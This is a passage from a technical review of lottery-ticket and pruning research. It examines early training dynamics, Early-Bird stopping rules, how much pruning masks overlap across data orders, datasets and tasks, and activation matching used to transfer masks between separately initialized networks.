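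A wider, shallower network with ten times as much warmup was less sensitive, but a change at the start still produced a barrier. If changing one weight out of about 270,000 changes where training ends up, any score computed at step 0 is unlikely to predict which weights will be large at the end. It might still find a mask that suits another good solution.

Pretrained models were far more stable, but longer pretraining did not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers. OLMo, a larger language model, also became less stable with more pretraining when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

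### What the first steps accomplish

If the useful change in the first few hundred steps were simple, one could imitate it and skip that training. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) looked for such a shortcut in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*. They first recorded a ResNet-20 over 4,000 steps, or ten passes through CIFAR-10. During roughly the first ten steps, the gradients were very large and many weights changed sign. The gradients then shrank, reaching a minimum near step 200 and levelling off by step 500. Accuracy rose to 55% by step 400, nearly 80% by step 2,000 and eventually 91.5%. Rewinding to step 500 gave most of the benefit, and rewinding to points after step 2,000 added almost nothing.

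They then altered the early weights of pruned networks before training them, using five seeds per experiment. Weights with the signs from step 500 and the magnitudes from step 0 trained no better than the step 0 weights. Weights with the magnitudes from step 500 and the signs from step 0 did substantially better, though not as well as the unaltered step 500 weights. Zhou and colleagues had found that signs alone were enough for small networks, but that result does not extend to this deeper network.

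Shuffling the step-500 weights within each layer erased the whole benefit, even though each layer kept the same values. Yet the networks tolerated random noise of half to one standard deviation of the starting weights. The early weights can be imprecise, but each must be roughly right for its position, and no known formula gives those values.

Early training did not need class labels to produce a good starting point for pruning. Training the full network to recognize how far an image had been rotated was enough, though it took 40 epochs, compared with 1.25 epochs of ordinary training. Blurred images with correct labels also worked after 40 epochs. Random labels gave no benefit, and neither did blurred images combined with the rotation task, except in a VGG network. The early training had to be done on the full network; training an already pruned network on rotations gave no benefit.

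In *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022) measured how much data is needed in the early phase of training. They trained the full network for a few hundred steps on a subset of the images, then ran iterative pruning on the whole dataset, rewinding the weights to the end of that short phase after each round. When the early phase used all the data, it had to last 400 steps for CIFAR-10 and 800 for CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 (a larger set of similar photographs), which is less than 3% of a training run.

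When the initial training phase was cut to half as many steps, a small random subset of the images gave at least as good a starting point as the full dataset. For CIFAR-100, 4.1% of the images was enough. That is about 2,000 images, which 400 steps of 128 images each would cover about 25 times. The easiest images worked even better, since half the steps on them matched the full number of steps on the whole dataset. The hardest images helped little on CIFAR-10. However, ranking the images by difficulty required training ten networks for about 7,800 steps each, so the shorter phase saved no computation overall.

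Finding a good starting point for pruning therefore takes little data and time, but Paul and colleagues still used the whole dataset and full training in every round to find the mask. This fits the argument in *No Free Prune* that a good mask must contain a lot of information about the data.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* gives some idea of what the early weights contribute in toy networks. It describes what a network learns as a set of codes, each a pattern of signs. Under the best of the masks it compared, many codes were already complete, or one sign short, before the sparse network started training. This was most common when the weights came from an early step of training rather than the very start. That mask came from a trained network.

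### Early-Bird tickets

You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Drawing early-bird tickets*, tried to read the mask itself from a partly trained network. They removed whole channels instead of single weights. In many image classifiers, a normalization layer multiplies each channel by a learned scaling factor, and they treated channels with small factors as unimportant. The procedure runs once per epoch:

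1. Mark a fixed share of the channels for removal, starting with the smallest factors.
2. Compare the marks with those of the previous epoch, using the normalized Hamming distance.
3. When the last five distances are all below 0.1, stop, remove the marked channels and continue training the others from their current values.

Good masks that removed half the channels appeared by about epoch 10 to 20 of 160. The comparison method, network slimming, ranks channels by the same factors but only after full training.

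| Network and dataset | Early-Bird | Early-Bird mask, fresh weights | Network slimming | Compute relative to network slimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 45% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 42% |
| PreResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 73.2% | 73.4% | 71.5% | 44% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 71.3% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 41% |

The early masks were thus at least as good as the late ones and took less than half the computation. The paper's reported energy savings of 5.8 to 10.7 times also rely on 8-bit arithmetic. On ImageNet, which was harder, a ResNet-50 with half its channels removed reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the full network, and took about 60% of the computation needed to train the full network once.

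It is unclear how much the particular channels mattered. Fresh weights did almost as well in three of the four cases, as Liu et al. had found for channel pruning in general. You et al. didn't compare their masks with random masks that keep the same number of channels in each layer. A few epochs of training may have been enough to find good layer widths, which is easier than finding the important channels.

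Later papers applied similar stopping rules to other units and networks. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) used one for the attention heads and neurons of transformers, comparing masks every twentieth of an epoch. *Early Transformers* (2024) compared the masks of successive epochs in transformers, and *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) extended the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *When to Prune?* trained the network until the ranking of its neurons stopped changing much, then removed the lowest-ranked ones.

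### Why a settled mask may not be the final one

These rules detect slow change, and slow change can add up. Suppose a mask keeps half the channels, and 1% of all channels switch between kept and removed in each epoch. That is a tenth of the Early-Bird threshold. After 100 epochs, the result depends on which channels switch:

| Channels that switch | Distance between successive masks | Overlap with the mask of 100 epochs earlier |
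|---|---|---|
| The same few, back and forth | 1% | about 99% |
| Random ones each time | 1% | about 57% |
| Different ones every time | 1% | 0% |

Chance alone would give an overlap of 50%, so in the second case the mask is almost unrelated to the earlier one. The distances between successive masks are identical in all three cases. Comparing masks more often makes the test easier to pass, because a mask can change less in a twentieth of an epoch than in a whole one.

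The amount of change the threshold allows also depends on the sparsity. A distance of 0.1 means that a tenth of the removed channels have been replaced if the mask removes half of all channels, but that half of them have been replaced if it removes only 10%.

Lowering the learning rate also makes masks look more stable, because fewer channels cross the cutoff in each epoch, whether or not their ranking has reached its final order. You et al. compared the masks from all 160 epochs of training and found rapid change for about 10 epochs, mild change until about epoch 80 and almost none after that. But they also cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 80. The mild change between epochs 10 and 80, when the rate was still high, is therefore better evidence that the ranking had settled than the near absence of change afterwards.

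Their own learning-rate experiment shows that slow movement doesn't make a mask good. They selected half the channels of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 from runs at two initial learning rates, then trained all the pruned networks with the same schedule:

| Initial learning rate of the selection run | Mask from epoch 10 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.1% | 71.1% | 69.1% | 69.7% |
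| 0.01 | 66.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 69.7% |

The lower rate should make successive masks more alike, yet its mask from epoch 10 was more than four points worse.

Comparing each early mask with the final one is a stronger test of whether the choice has settled, but few studies give figures for it. You and colleagues include it in their all-pairs comparison, but only as a heat map with colours rescaled for each network. *LOFT* (2022) has a similar map for the filters of a wide ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The ranking changed quickly for about 15 epochs, then more slowly, and became fully stable only at about epoch 60, so the masks from the first few epochs would have differed noticeably from the final one.

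An early mask's agreement with the final mask does not measure its quality. In the high-rate run above, the masks from epochs 10 and 20 did better than the final mask. An early mask can be one of many adequate masks even if full training would produce a different one.

### Early rankings in language models

*GradPruner* (Huang, Cheng and Wang, 2026) compared early and final rankings of whole layers in Llama 3.1 8B during fine-tuning. It scored each layer by summing the squared gradients of its weights, averaged over the steps so far. The gradients came from LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. After 1% of the steps, the 20 highest-scoring layers closely matched the 20 highest at the end. Pruning guided by the early scores removed 40% of the parameters and lowered accuracy by about 1%.

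Even random choices of layers would overlap substantially. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so two random sets of 20 share 12.5 layers on average and always at least 8. If the final score uses the same running average, it also includes the early gradients, which count heavily if gradients are largest while the loss is falling fastest. A stable ranking of 32 layers is weak evidence that the ranking of billions of individual weights is stable.

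In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make a published model hard for others to fine-tune. They pretrained a language model with about 1.1 billion weights but updated only 70% of them, leaving the rest at their random starting values. To choose which individual weights to update, they used a mask that selected those with the largest gradients on the current batch. They fixed the mask once the Jaccard similarity between successive masks had been at least 0.99 for five steps, which happened within the first 500 of 20,000 steps.

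Neighbouring masks were nearly identical, whereas chance would give a similarity of only 0.54. But the learning rate was still rising over the first 2,000 steps and reached at most a quarter of its peak, so the weights barely moved between masks. The rule doesn't compare the mask with one from later in pretraining.

Wang and colleagues also tried a random mask of the same size in place of the early mask. The resulting model did about as well before fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence because several scores were close to guessing. With the early mask, for example, the model scored 50.8% on a sentiment task with two possible answers. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the model with the random mask did better on most tasks. The early mask therefore affected later adaptation differently from a random one, but the experiment doesn't show that it picked out weights needed for pretraining.

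### Removing weights during a single run

Choosing the entire mask at one early moment may be unnecessarily difficult. An alternative is to remove a few weights at a time during training, taking only those that look least useful at each point. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* does this by increasing sparsity linearly. In every epoch, it permanently removes the smallest-magnitude weights remaining across the whole network.

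To reach 72.9% sparsity over 200 epochs, this schedule removes about 7% of the weights by epoch 20 and half of them by about epoch 138. The early removals are permanent but few, and most of the mask is determined late. In a test with five seeds, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the full network's accuracy at sparsities from 70% to 85%. So some weights can be identified as dispensable early in training without knowing which of the others will matter most.

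The paper also compares its 95.1% accuracy with 90.5% for a lottery ticket, which is probably misleading. Frankle and Carbin called their network ResNet-18, but Frankle and colleagues later noted that it was a ResNet-20. That network has about 274,000 weights, while a standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million, and this difference may account for much of the accuracy gap.

### How training length changes the mask

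Longer training changes a magnitude mask partly because of weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos used a decay of 0.0001, a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. The momentum makes each step's effect about ten times larger in the long run, so a weight changed only by decay would shrink by about 0.01% per step. It would keep 95% of its starting size after 500 steps and 82% after 2,000, but only about 4% after 31,000, just before the learning rate first drops.

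A mask based on magnitudes at step 500 still largely reflects which weights started large. Later in training, a weight stays large despite weight decay only if gradient updates keep pushing it away from zero. The mask therefore retains more of the random initialization when the run is shorter, weight decay is weaker, or the learning rate is low.

The total amount of training can also change the mask even when accuracy stays the same. Paganini and Forde (2020), in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, pruned LeNet networks on MNIST over five seeds, training for 30 epochs in each round. In one version, they reset the surviving weights to their starting values after each round, so every mask was based on weights trained for 30 epochs. In the other, the surviving weights kept their trained values and had trained for 300 epochs by the tenth round.

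The two versions reached similar accuracy, but their masks grew further apart with every round in all layers. With resets, pruning tended to remove all the connections from certain input channels. This pattern disappeared without resets, and the surviving weights kept growing from round to round. The versions differed in resetting as well as in length of training, so length alone may not explain the difference in masks. Still, networks with the same starting weights and similar accuracy can end up with clearly different masks.

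## The same starting weights trained again with another data order or dataset

Comparing masks weight by weight is fairer when the runs share their starting weights, because each neuron then begins in the same state in every run. If two such runs keep different weights, the cause must be the data, their order or some other random choice during training. Researchers have rarely measured the overlap between the masks of such runs directly. Most measurements date from 2020 and 2021, and those that vary only the data order come from small image classifiers.

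### Five runs from each of five starts

Grosse and Backes drew five sets of starting weights for each network and trained it five times from each set, varying the order of the data. They used small convolutional networks of roughly 50,000 weights on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained for 15 epochs at a time and pruned in six steps. The five runs from each set make ten pairs, so each network gave 50 comparisons between masks from the same starting weights.

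With half of the weights removed, two masks typically shared 45% to 55% of their kept weights, compared with 50% for random masks. The overlap differed most from 50% in the first layer of the FashionMNIST network, where it ranged from about 40% to 65%. The masks that keep half of the weights are the most relevant for the small networks, because the accuracy of these networks was best after the first two pruning steps and then declined.

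According to the captions, the sparser masks removed 80% of the weights for FashionMNIST and 90% for both CIFAR-10 networks, but the text gives 95% and 98% for the two CIFAR-10 networks. Grosse and Backes put the chance overlap at about 10%, 5% and 2.5%. They must be dividing the number of shared weights by the size of one mask, since dividing by the combined size of both would give 25%, not 50%, for the half-pruned networks. Calculated this way, the chance figures fit masks that remove about 90%, 95% and 98% of the weights. If so, the captions are one pruning step behind, as if someone had counted the steps from zero.

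| Network and dataset | Chance overlap | Layer | Data order free to vary | Randomness partly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, FashionMNIST | 10% | second | 5–15% | 30–60% |
| Small network, FashionMNIST | 10% | fourth | about 10% | 30–40% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 5% | second | 0–12% | 5–45% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 5% | fourth | about 5% | 15–25% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | first | 0–12.5% | 12.5–92% |
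| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | eleventh | 0–5% | 5–25% |

When the data order was not fixed, the overlaps stayed around the chance level, with a wider spread in small layers. The first layer of the FashionMNIST network has only 150 weights, so a mask that keeps a tenth of them keeps 15. Some pairs of masks there shared four of their 15 weights, an overlap of 26%. Chance alone would produce an overlap at least that large in about two of the 50 comparisons. The fourth layer is more informative because it has 10,080 weights. The standard deviation of its chance overlap is only 0.9 percentage points, so an excess of a few points would have been easy to see.

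Grosse and Backes also looked for weights that all five runs from the same start kept. With half of the weights removed, a weight in one mask has a 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, chance of being in the other four. The observed share was at most slightly higher, at about 7% to 10% on FashionMNIST and about 8% on CIFAR-10. By the third pruning step it had fallen to zero. The share of weights that no run kept was also close to chance. It was 2% to 3% at 50% sparsity, compared with an expected 3%, and about 30% at 80% sparsity, compared with an expected 33%.

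The runs might still have learned the same network with its neurons in a different order. Reordering neurons does not change a network's outputs, so Grosse and Backes compared the outputs of the pruned networks and found no two that were identical. This rules out exact reordered copies, but not runs that learned the same features in a different order with small differences, because their outputs would also differ slightly.

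Repeating the experiments with some of the randomness fixed raised the overlaps well above chance, as the last column of the table shows. Nearly all the overlaps in the small networks were then statistically significant, but fewer than half of those in the ResNet at its highest sparsity were. Accuracy was also slightly higher. The paper doesn't specify which random choices were fixed, so the size of the increase in overlap is hard to interpret.

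Another result casts some doubt on the first experiment. When the data order was free to vary, the surviving weights' final values had almost no correlation with their starting values. When randomness was partly fixed, the rank correlation was above 0.65 in every layer of the FashionMNIST network and mostly above 0.7 in the small CIFAR-10 network. Fixing the data order makes different runs more alike, but there is no obvious reason it should keep a run closer to its own starting point. Runs that shared starting weights but had a varying data order also gave slightly less similar outputs than runs from different starting weights. The runs with a varying data order may not have begun from the saved weights. If so, their starting weights differed, and chance-level overlap would be unsurprising.

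### Copies that share their first epochs

Movva, Frankle and Carbin (2021) obtained a similar result with a different network in *Studying the Consistency and Composability of Lottery Ticket Pruning Masks*. They trained several copies of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights, each with its own data order. Magnitude pruning gave the copies masks that were "not much more similar than chance". The masks overlapped significantly more when the copies shared their first few epochs of training and then separated.

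This fits the branching test, in which Frankle and colleagues found that two copies of a ResNet-20 end up linearly connected if they share about the first five epochs. Linear connection does not guarantee similar masks, so the increase in overlap is a separate finding. It suggests that the first few epochs help determine which weights end up large, as well as which low-loss region the network reaches. The starting weights of this network affect the mask much less.

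Movva and colleagues then tested whether several runs could identify the important weights better than one. They combined the siblings' masks by union, which keeps every weight that at least one sibling kept, and by intersection, which keeps only those that all of them kept. After retraining, the networks with the two kinds of mask performed very similarly, even with ten siblings, and both matched ordinary one-shot magnitude pruning at the same sparsity.

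The union and the intersection select weights by very different standards. Suppose we combine masks from ten siblings to keep 20% of the weights, and the masks are independent. For the intersection, each mask must keep about 85% of the weights, since 0.85¹⁰ is about 0.2. The combined mask then excludes any weight that ranks in the bottom 15% for even one sibling. For the union, each mask keeps only the top 2.2%, and the combined mask includes any weight that ranks that high for at least one sibling.

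| How ten independent masks are combined to keep 20% | Share each sibling keeps | What a weight needs to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 85% | No sibling ranks it in the bottom 15% |
| Union | 2.2% | At least one sibling ranks it in the top 2.2% |

The intersection of the ten siblings' masks performed only as well as the other masks. If a few weights were important in every run, it should have performed better, because ten runs should identify those weights more reliably than one. The simplest explanation is that many different sets of weights are about equally good, so a weight discarded in one run can still be useful in another. The tie could also arise if performance depends mainly on how many weights are kept in each layer. Those numbers may well be similar across siblings even when the individual weights kept differ.

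### Masks that transfer and masks that training would find again

A mask found on one dataset can be stable on another in two ways. It can transfer, meaning that the network pruned with it also trains well on the second dataset, which accuracy measures. Alternatively, training and pruning on the second dataset can select the same weights again, which the overlap between the two masks measures. Neither measurement tests for the other kind of stability.

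The two-weight network used earlier shows that a mask can transfer to a second task even when it shares no weights with the mask found on that task. When the correct output is 10x, training moves the weights from 8.5 and 0.5 to 9 and 1, so pruning keeps w₁. When the correct output is −10x, training lowers both weights by 9.5, to −1 and −9, so pruning keeps w₂. But w₁ alone can be trained to −10, so the first mask transfers perfectly to the second task.

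In the best-known experiments on changed data, reported in *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) measured transfer by pruning VGG-19 and ResNet-50 networks on one image dataset and training the resulting tickets on another. Their six datasets were FashionMNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places365 (photographs of scenes). They pruned for 30 rounds, until about 0.1% of the weights were left, and used six seeds. They gave the output layer fresh random weights because a new dataset can have a different number of classes.

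The first experiment tested a small change of data by splitting CIFAR-10 into two halves of 25,000 images each. Tickets found on one half did well when trained on the other. For ResNet-50, however, tickets from either half beat random ones only when almost all the weights had been removed, and did worse than random ones when few had been.

Tickets also transferred between datasets. On all six target datasets, tickets from ImageNet and Places365 came close to the accuracy of tickets found on the target dataset. Tickets from smaller datasets transferred less well. The number of classes seemed to matter as well as the number of images, since tickets from CIFAR-100 consistently transferred better than those from CIFAR-10, although both datasets have 50,000 training images. Morcos and colleagues also tried two optimizers (rules that turn gradients into weight changes) on VGG-19. These were stochastic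 gradient descent with momentum and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Tickets found with one optimizer also worked with the other.

But the successful transfers do not show that the particular weights were important on both datasets. The random tickets in the comparison had new weight values and a mask shuffled across the whole network, which changed the share of weights kept in each layer. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with fresh weight values, Morcos and colleagues found that shuffling the mask within each layer reduced accuracy somewhat, while shuffling it across layers reduced it dramatically. Much of a transferred ticket's advantage could therefore come from keeping a good share of weights in each layer, and those shares may well be similar for similar datasets.

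The transferred tickets also kept some training, because Morcos and colleagues rewound the weights to their values after one epoch on the four smaller datasets and after three epochs on ImageNet and Places365. With 512 images per step, that is about 100 steps on CIFAR-10 but about 7,500 on ImageNet. An ImageNet ticket had therefore learned much more about photographs before it was transferred, which may explain some of its success. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tickets had the same amount of early training, so the comparison between them does not have this problem.

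Even with these advantages, most transferred tickets did slightly worse than tickets from the target dataset. VGG-19 on FashionMNIST was an exception. When few weights were removed, it overfitted badly, and tickets from other datasets did much better than those from FashionMNIST. All the transfers were between image classification tasks and between networks of the same design, so they don't show whether a mask for images would help with text.

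### How much masks from different tasks overlap

Paganini and Forde (2020), in *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets*, measured how well tickets transfer between datasets and how much their masks overlap. They tested four networks on each of seven image datasets with six seeds, using the same starting weights for every mask in a comparison. At sparsities of about 75% to 85%, each ticket did best on the dataset it came from, but tickets from other datasets generally remained competitive. The masks were largely different, even for similar datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so identical masks do not explain why the tickets transferred.

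On the smallest network, a LeNet with about 48,000 weights, masks from different datasets still shared 6% to 10% of their kept weights after 19 rounds of pruning. By then each mask kept only 1.4% of the network, or about 690 weights, so the overlap was four to seven times what random selection from the whole network would give. Paganini and Forde call these shared weights a "core backbone".

Uneven pruning could account for much of this. Paganini and Forde ranked all the weights in the network together, which they note can leave some layers almost intact. If each mask kept 75 of the 150 weights in a small first layer and 615 of the other 47,850, two masks would share about 37 weights in the first layer and 8 in the rest by chance. That total of 45 is 6.5% of the mask, without any common core.

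Grosse and Backes avoided this problem by comparing masks from different datasets layer by layer, using shared starting weights and partly fixed randomness. In the fourth layer, masks for FashionMNIST overlapped with those for MNIST or CIFAR-10 by 7.5% to 15%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The excess over chance was smaller in most other layers, and smaller overall than between runs on the same dataset. Some of the overlap between runs on one dataset therefore comes from shared factors other than the data, such as the starting weights.

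Paganini and Forde also compared seven pruning methods on the same dataset and starting weights. The methods removed single weights or whole channels and ranked them in different ways. Several produced networks of similar accuracy that kept few or none of the same weights. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a method that removes whole channels cannot produce the same mask as one that removes scattered weights. Still, the results show that a weight's absence from one good mask is poor evidence that the network could not use it.

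### Masks that several tasks agree on

Paganini and Forde tested whether keeping only the weights shared by masks from different tasks gives a better ticket. They trained a copy of the same network on each of five ten-class datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They then pruned each copy for two rounds and kept only the weights that survived in all five.

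Two rounds of pruning leave 64% of the weights in each copy. Five independent masks of that size would share about 11% of the network's weights, since 0.64⁵ is 0.107. The consensus masks kept about 15% of LeNet and 25% of each of the three larger networks, AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The masks from different tasks therefore overlapped more than independent masks would, though uneven pruning again accounts for some of the overlap.

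The starting weights probably account for some of the agreement between the five tasks too, since a weight can survive pruning on all of them because it started large as well as because it is useful for all of them. Paganini and Forde trained with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay, and under these conditions large starting weights tend to stay large. Ordinary AlexNet tickets of similar sparsity kept weights with a wider spread of starting values than the consensus ticket, which suggests that starting size helped weights survive.

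After retraining, the consensus tickets were about as accurate as ordinary tickets of the same sparsity, apart from some failed runs on SVHN. As with the siblings, the weights that several runs had in common were not noticeably better. Using consensus did save time, because the five copies can train in parallel for two rounds, while ordinary pruning needs six to nine successive rounds to reach the same sparsity.

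### Newer measurements

Two studies from 2026 report how much masks overlap when the data changes, but neither trains one random network twice on the same images. *Routing the Lottery* (Stefański, Presta and Byra, 2026) looked for a separate mask for each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It used iterative magnitude pruning on a network of about 126,000 weights, training separately on each class from the same random starting values. The masks had a mean Jaccard similarity of about 0.86 in shallow layers and 0.31 in deep ones.

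These averages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of each layer the masks kept, because two random masks would have a similarity of 0.86 if each kept about 92% of a layer, and 0.31 if each kept about 47%. Comparing pairs of classes is more informative. In the deep layers, masks for related animals such as cats, dogs, horses and deer had similarities of 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for unrelated classes. The data therefore seem to influence which weights survive, but the effect is small compared with the differences that remain between any two masks.

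The similarity between the class masks also rose sharply once pruning went beyond about 70% to 80% of the weights, just as accuracy collapsed. Smaller masks are less similar by chance, so their size can't explain the rise. Stefański and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the masks have lost the weights that made them specialized. High overlap between masks therefore doesn't always mean that they contain the right weights.

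Tscheschner and colleagues studied active learning, in which a model repeatedly selects the images that people should label next. They started from the same pretrained weights and compared six selection rules, which chose different training images. The roughly tenfold excess in Jaccard similarity mentioned earlier means that, at 95% sparsity, two final masks shared about 41% of their kept weights, compared with 5% expected by chance. Tscheschner and colleagues suggest that the runs converge on a shared core of weights and also keep others specific to each selection rule.

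However, the runs shared much more than a random start. They began from weights trained on the unlabelled images. The first round also used the same labelled images for all six rules, so the first masks were identical. Each later round restored some removed weights at random, retrained the network and pruned it again. If the first round removed 66% of the weights, the rate in the paper's sparsity tests, most later choices came from the same remaining third. That alone could raise the overlap expected by chance from 5% to about 15%. The rest of the excess overlap could come from pretraining, as it can in fine-tuning runs that share a pretrained model.

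In the same paper, Tscheschner and colleagues tested whether an early mask stays useful as the training set grows. They used iterative magnitude pruning on the first labelled images of CIFAR-100, between 10 and 50 per class, to find a mask that removed 95% of the weights. They kept this mask through nine rounds of added labels, retraining from the same pretrained weights each time, and averaged the results over five seeds. At first the fixed mask did about as well as their own method, which revises the mask in every round. It then fell steadily further behind the full network, while the revised masks stayed close.

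Morcos and colleagues found that a mask from one half of CIFAR-10 worked on the other half, but the two halves were the same size and had the same mix of images. In the active-learning experiment, the training set grew, and the added images were the hardest for the model to classify. A mask that works for a few thousand images may therefore be inadequate for a larger and harder set from the same source, even with the same starting weights.

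## Matching the important weights of networks that started differently

When two networks start from different weights, a weight at the same position in both need not have the same role. It may lead into the first hidden neuron of each network, but that neuron may learn to detect horizontal edges in one and green patches in the other. All the neurons in a layer start with weights drawn from the same distribution, so nothing ties a feature to a position. If two layers of 512 neurons learned the same 512 features in two random orders, on average only one feature would be at the same position in both.

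Unlike hidden neurons, a network's inputs and outputs keep the same meaning in every run. Pixel 17, for example, is always the same pixel. Masks from different starts can therefore overlap by more than chance in the first layer, for instance because both drop the connections from blank edge pixels. In the middle layers, we can learn little from the overlap until we match the neurons in one network to those in the other.

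### Activation matching

A neuron's activation is the value it outputs for a given input. Two neurons that are high on the same images and low on the same images probably respond to similar features, and activation matching pairs them on that basis. To match a trained network A to a trained network B, one works through the layers from the input onwards:

1. Run the same training images through both networks and record every neuron's activation on every image.
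2. Correlate each neuron in A's layer with each neuron in B's. For a layer of n neurons this gives an n × n table. (Adnan and colleagues fill the table with sums of products of the activations.)
3. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. This is known as the assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it without trying all n! pairings.
4. Move each of A's neurons to the position of its partner in B. This reorders the rows of the layer's weight matrix, which hold the incoming weights, and the columns of the next layer's matrix, which hold the outgoing weights.

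Reordering a layer's neurons with the permutation matrix P, and the previous layer's neurons with Q, changes the layer's weight matrix W to P · W · Qᵀ. The same formula reorders the layer's mask.

Suppose a layer has three neurons with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A1 and A2 both correlate best with B3. Pairing B3 with A1, the stronger match, leaves B2 for A2 and gives a total of 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.1. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B3 gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.5, which is the best possible. So A1 moves to position 2, A2 to position 3 and A3 to position 1. If the layer has three inputs and two outputs, A's mask might change as follows:

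| Position | Inputs kept, before | Outputs kept, before | Neuron moved here | Inputs kept, after | Outputs kept, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 | A3 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 | A1 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 | A2 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 |

Each neuron keeps the same connections as before, but the two versions of the incoming mask share only one of their four kept weights. This 25% overlap is lower than the 44% expected by chance.

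An alternative, weight matching, pairs neurons whose weights are similar. The order of a neuron's incoming weights depends on the order of the neurons in the previous layer, so the algorithm has to go through the layers repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues use a version that takes the layers in random order, so two runs on the same pair of networks may produce different pairings. Repeating the matching on one pair would measure how much the pairings vary because of the algorithm. Without that check, a poor match is weak evidence that the networks themselves differ.

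### Moving a mask to a network with a new start

Adnan and colleagues used activation matching to find out why a ticket's mask works poorly with new starting weights. They trained two full networks, A and B, from different random starts and found a mask for A by iterative magnitude pruning. They then matched A to B, reordered A's mask accordingly, and trained only the weights in B that the reordered mask kept, starting from their values at an early epoch. For comparison, they trained B with the mask in its original order, and A with its own mask from A's early weights.

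In this table the networks start from their weights at epoch 25. Training lasted 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Weights removed | A with its own mask | B with the permuted mask | B with the unpermuted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 91.4% | 90.0% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 90.4% | 88.2% | 87.0% |
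| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 89.3% | 86.2% | 85.7% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 91.1% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 90.9% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80% | 72.2% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 90% | 70.7% | 66.4% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 95% | 68.1% | 62.8% | 60.8% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three runs. Reordering the mask raised accuracy in every row, by between 0.3 and 2 percentage points, but only VGG-11 came close to the original ticket's accuracy. Training VGG-11 with the unpermuted mask was unstable above 90% sparsity, so the paper leaves those results out. On ImageNet, with 95% of the weights removed, reordering recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost by moving the mask to a new initialization. Adnan and colleagues suspect that the matching was poor, partly because they used only a small subset of the training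 images for it. The loss barrier that remained after matching was also larger than on CIFAR.

The masks in the last two columns keep exactly the same number of weights in each layer, and both networks start from the same values, so the positions of the kept weights must matter to some extent. The benefit may not depend on which individual weights are kept, though. Reordering moves each neuron together with its number of kept connections, so B might benefit simply from having the right neurons densely connected. Keeping each neuron's number of connections but shuffling which inputs they come from would test this.

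The benefit depended on how far B had already trained. These are the results for a ResNet-20 with four times the usual width, on CIFAR-10 with 97% of the weights removed:

| Starting weights taken from | A with its own mask | B with the permuted mask | B with the unpermuted mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 93.0% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| Epoch 5 | 94.8% | 93.5% | 92.8% |
| Epoch 25 | 94.9% | 94.1% | 92.7% |
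| Epoch 100 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 91.9% |

From B's untrained weights, the permuted mask gained only 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. A's own ticket did hardly better from step 0. Early training then improved the results of both masks that suited their network, but not those of the unpermuted one. This makes sense if early training prepares particular weights for particular roles, since an unsuitable mask removes many of the prepared weights. Although the paper's title refers to sparse training from random initialization, B has to train as a full network for several epochs before the mask is of much use.

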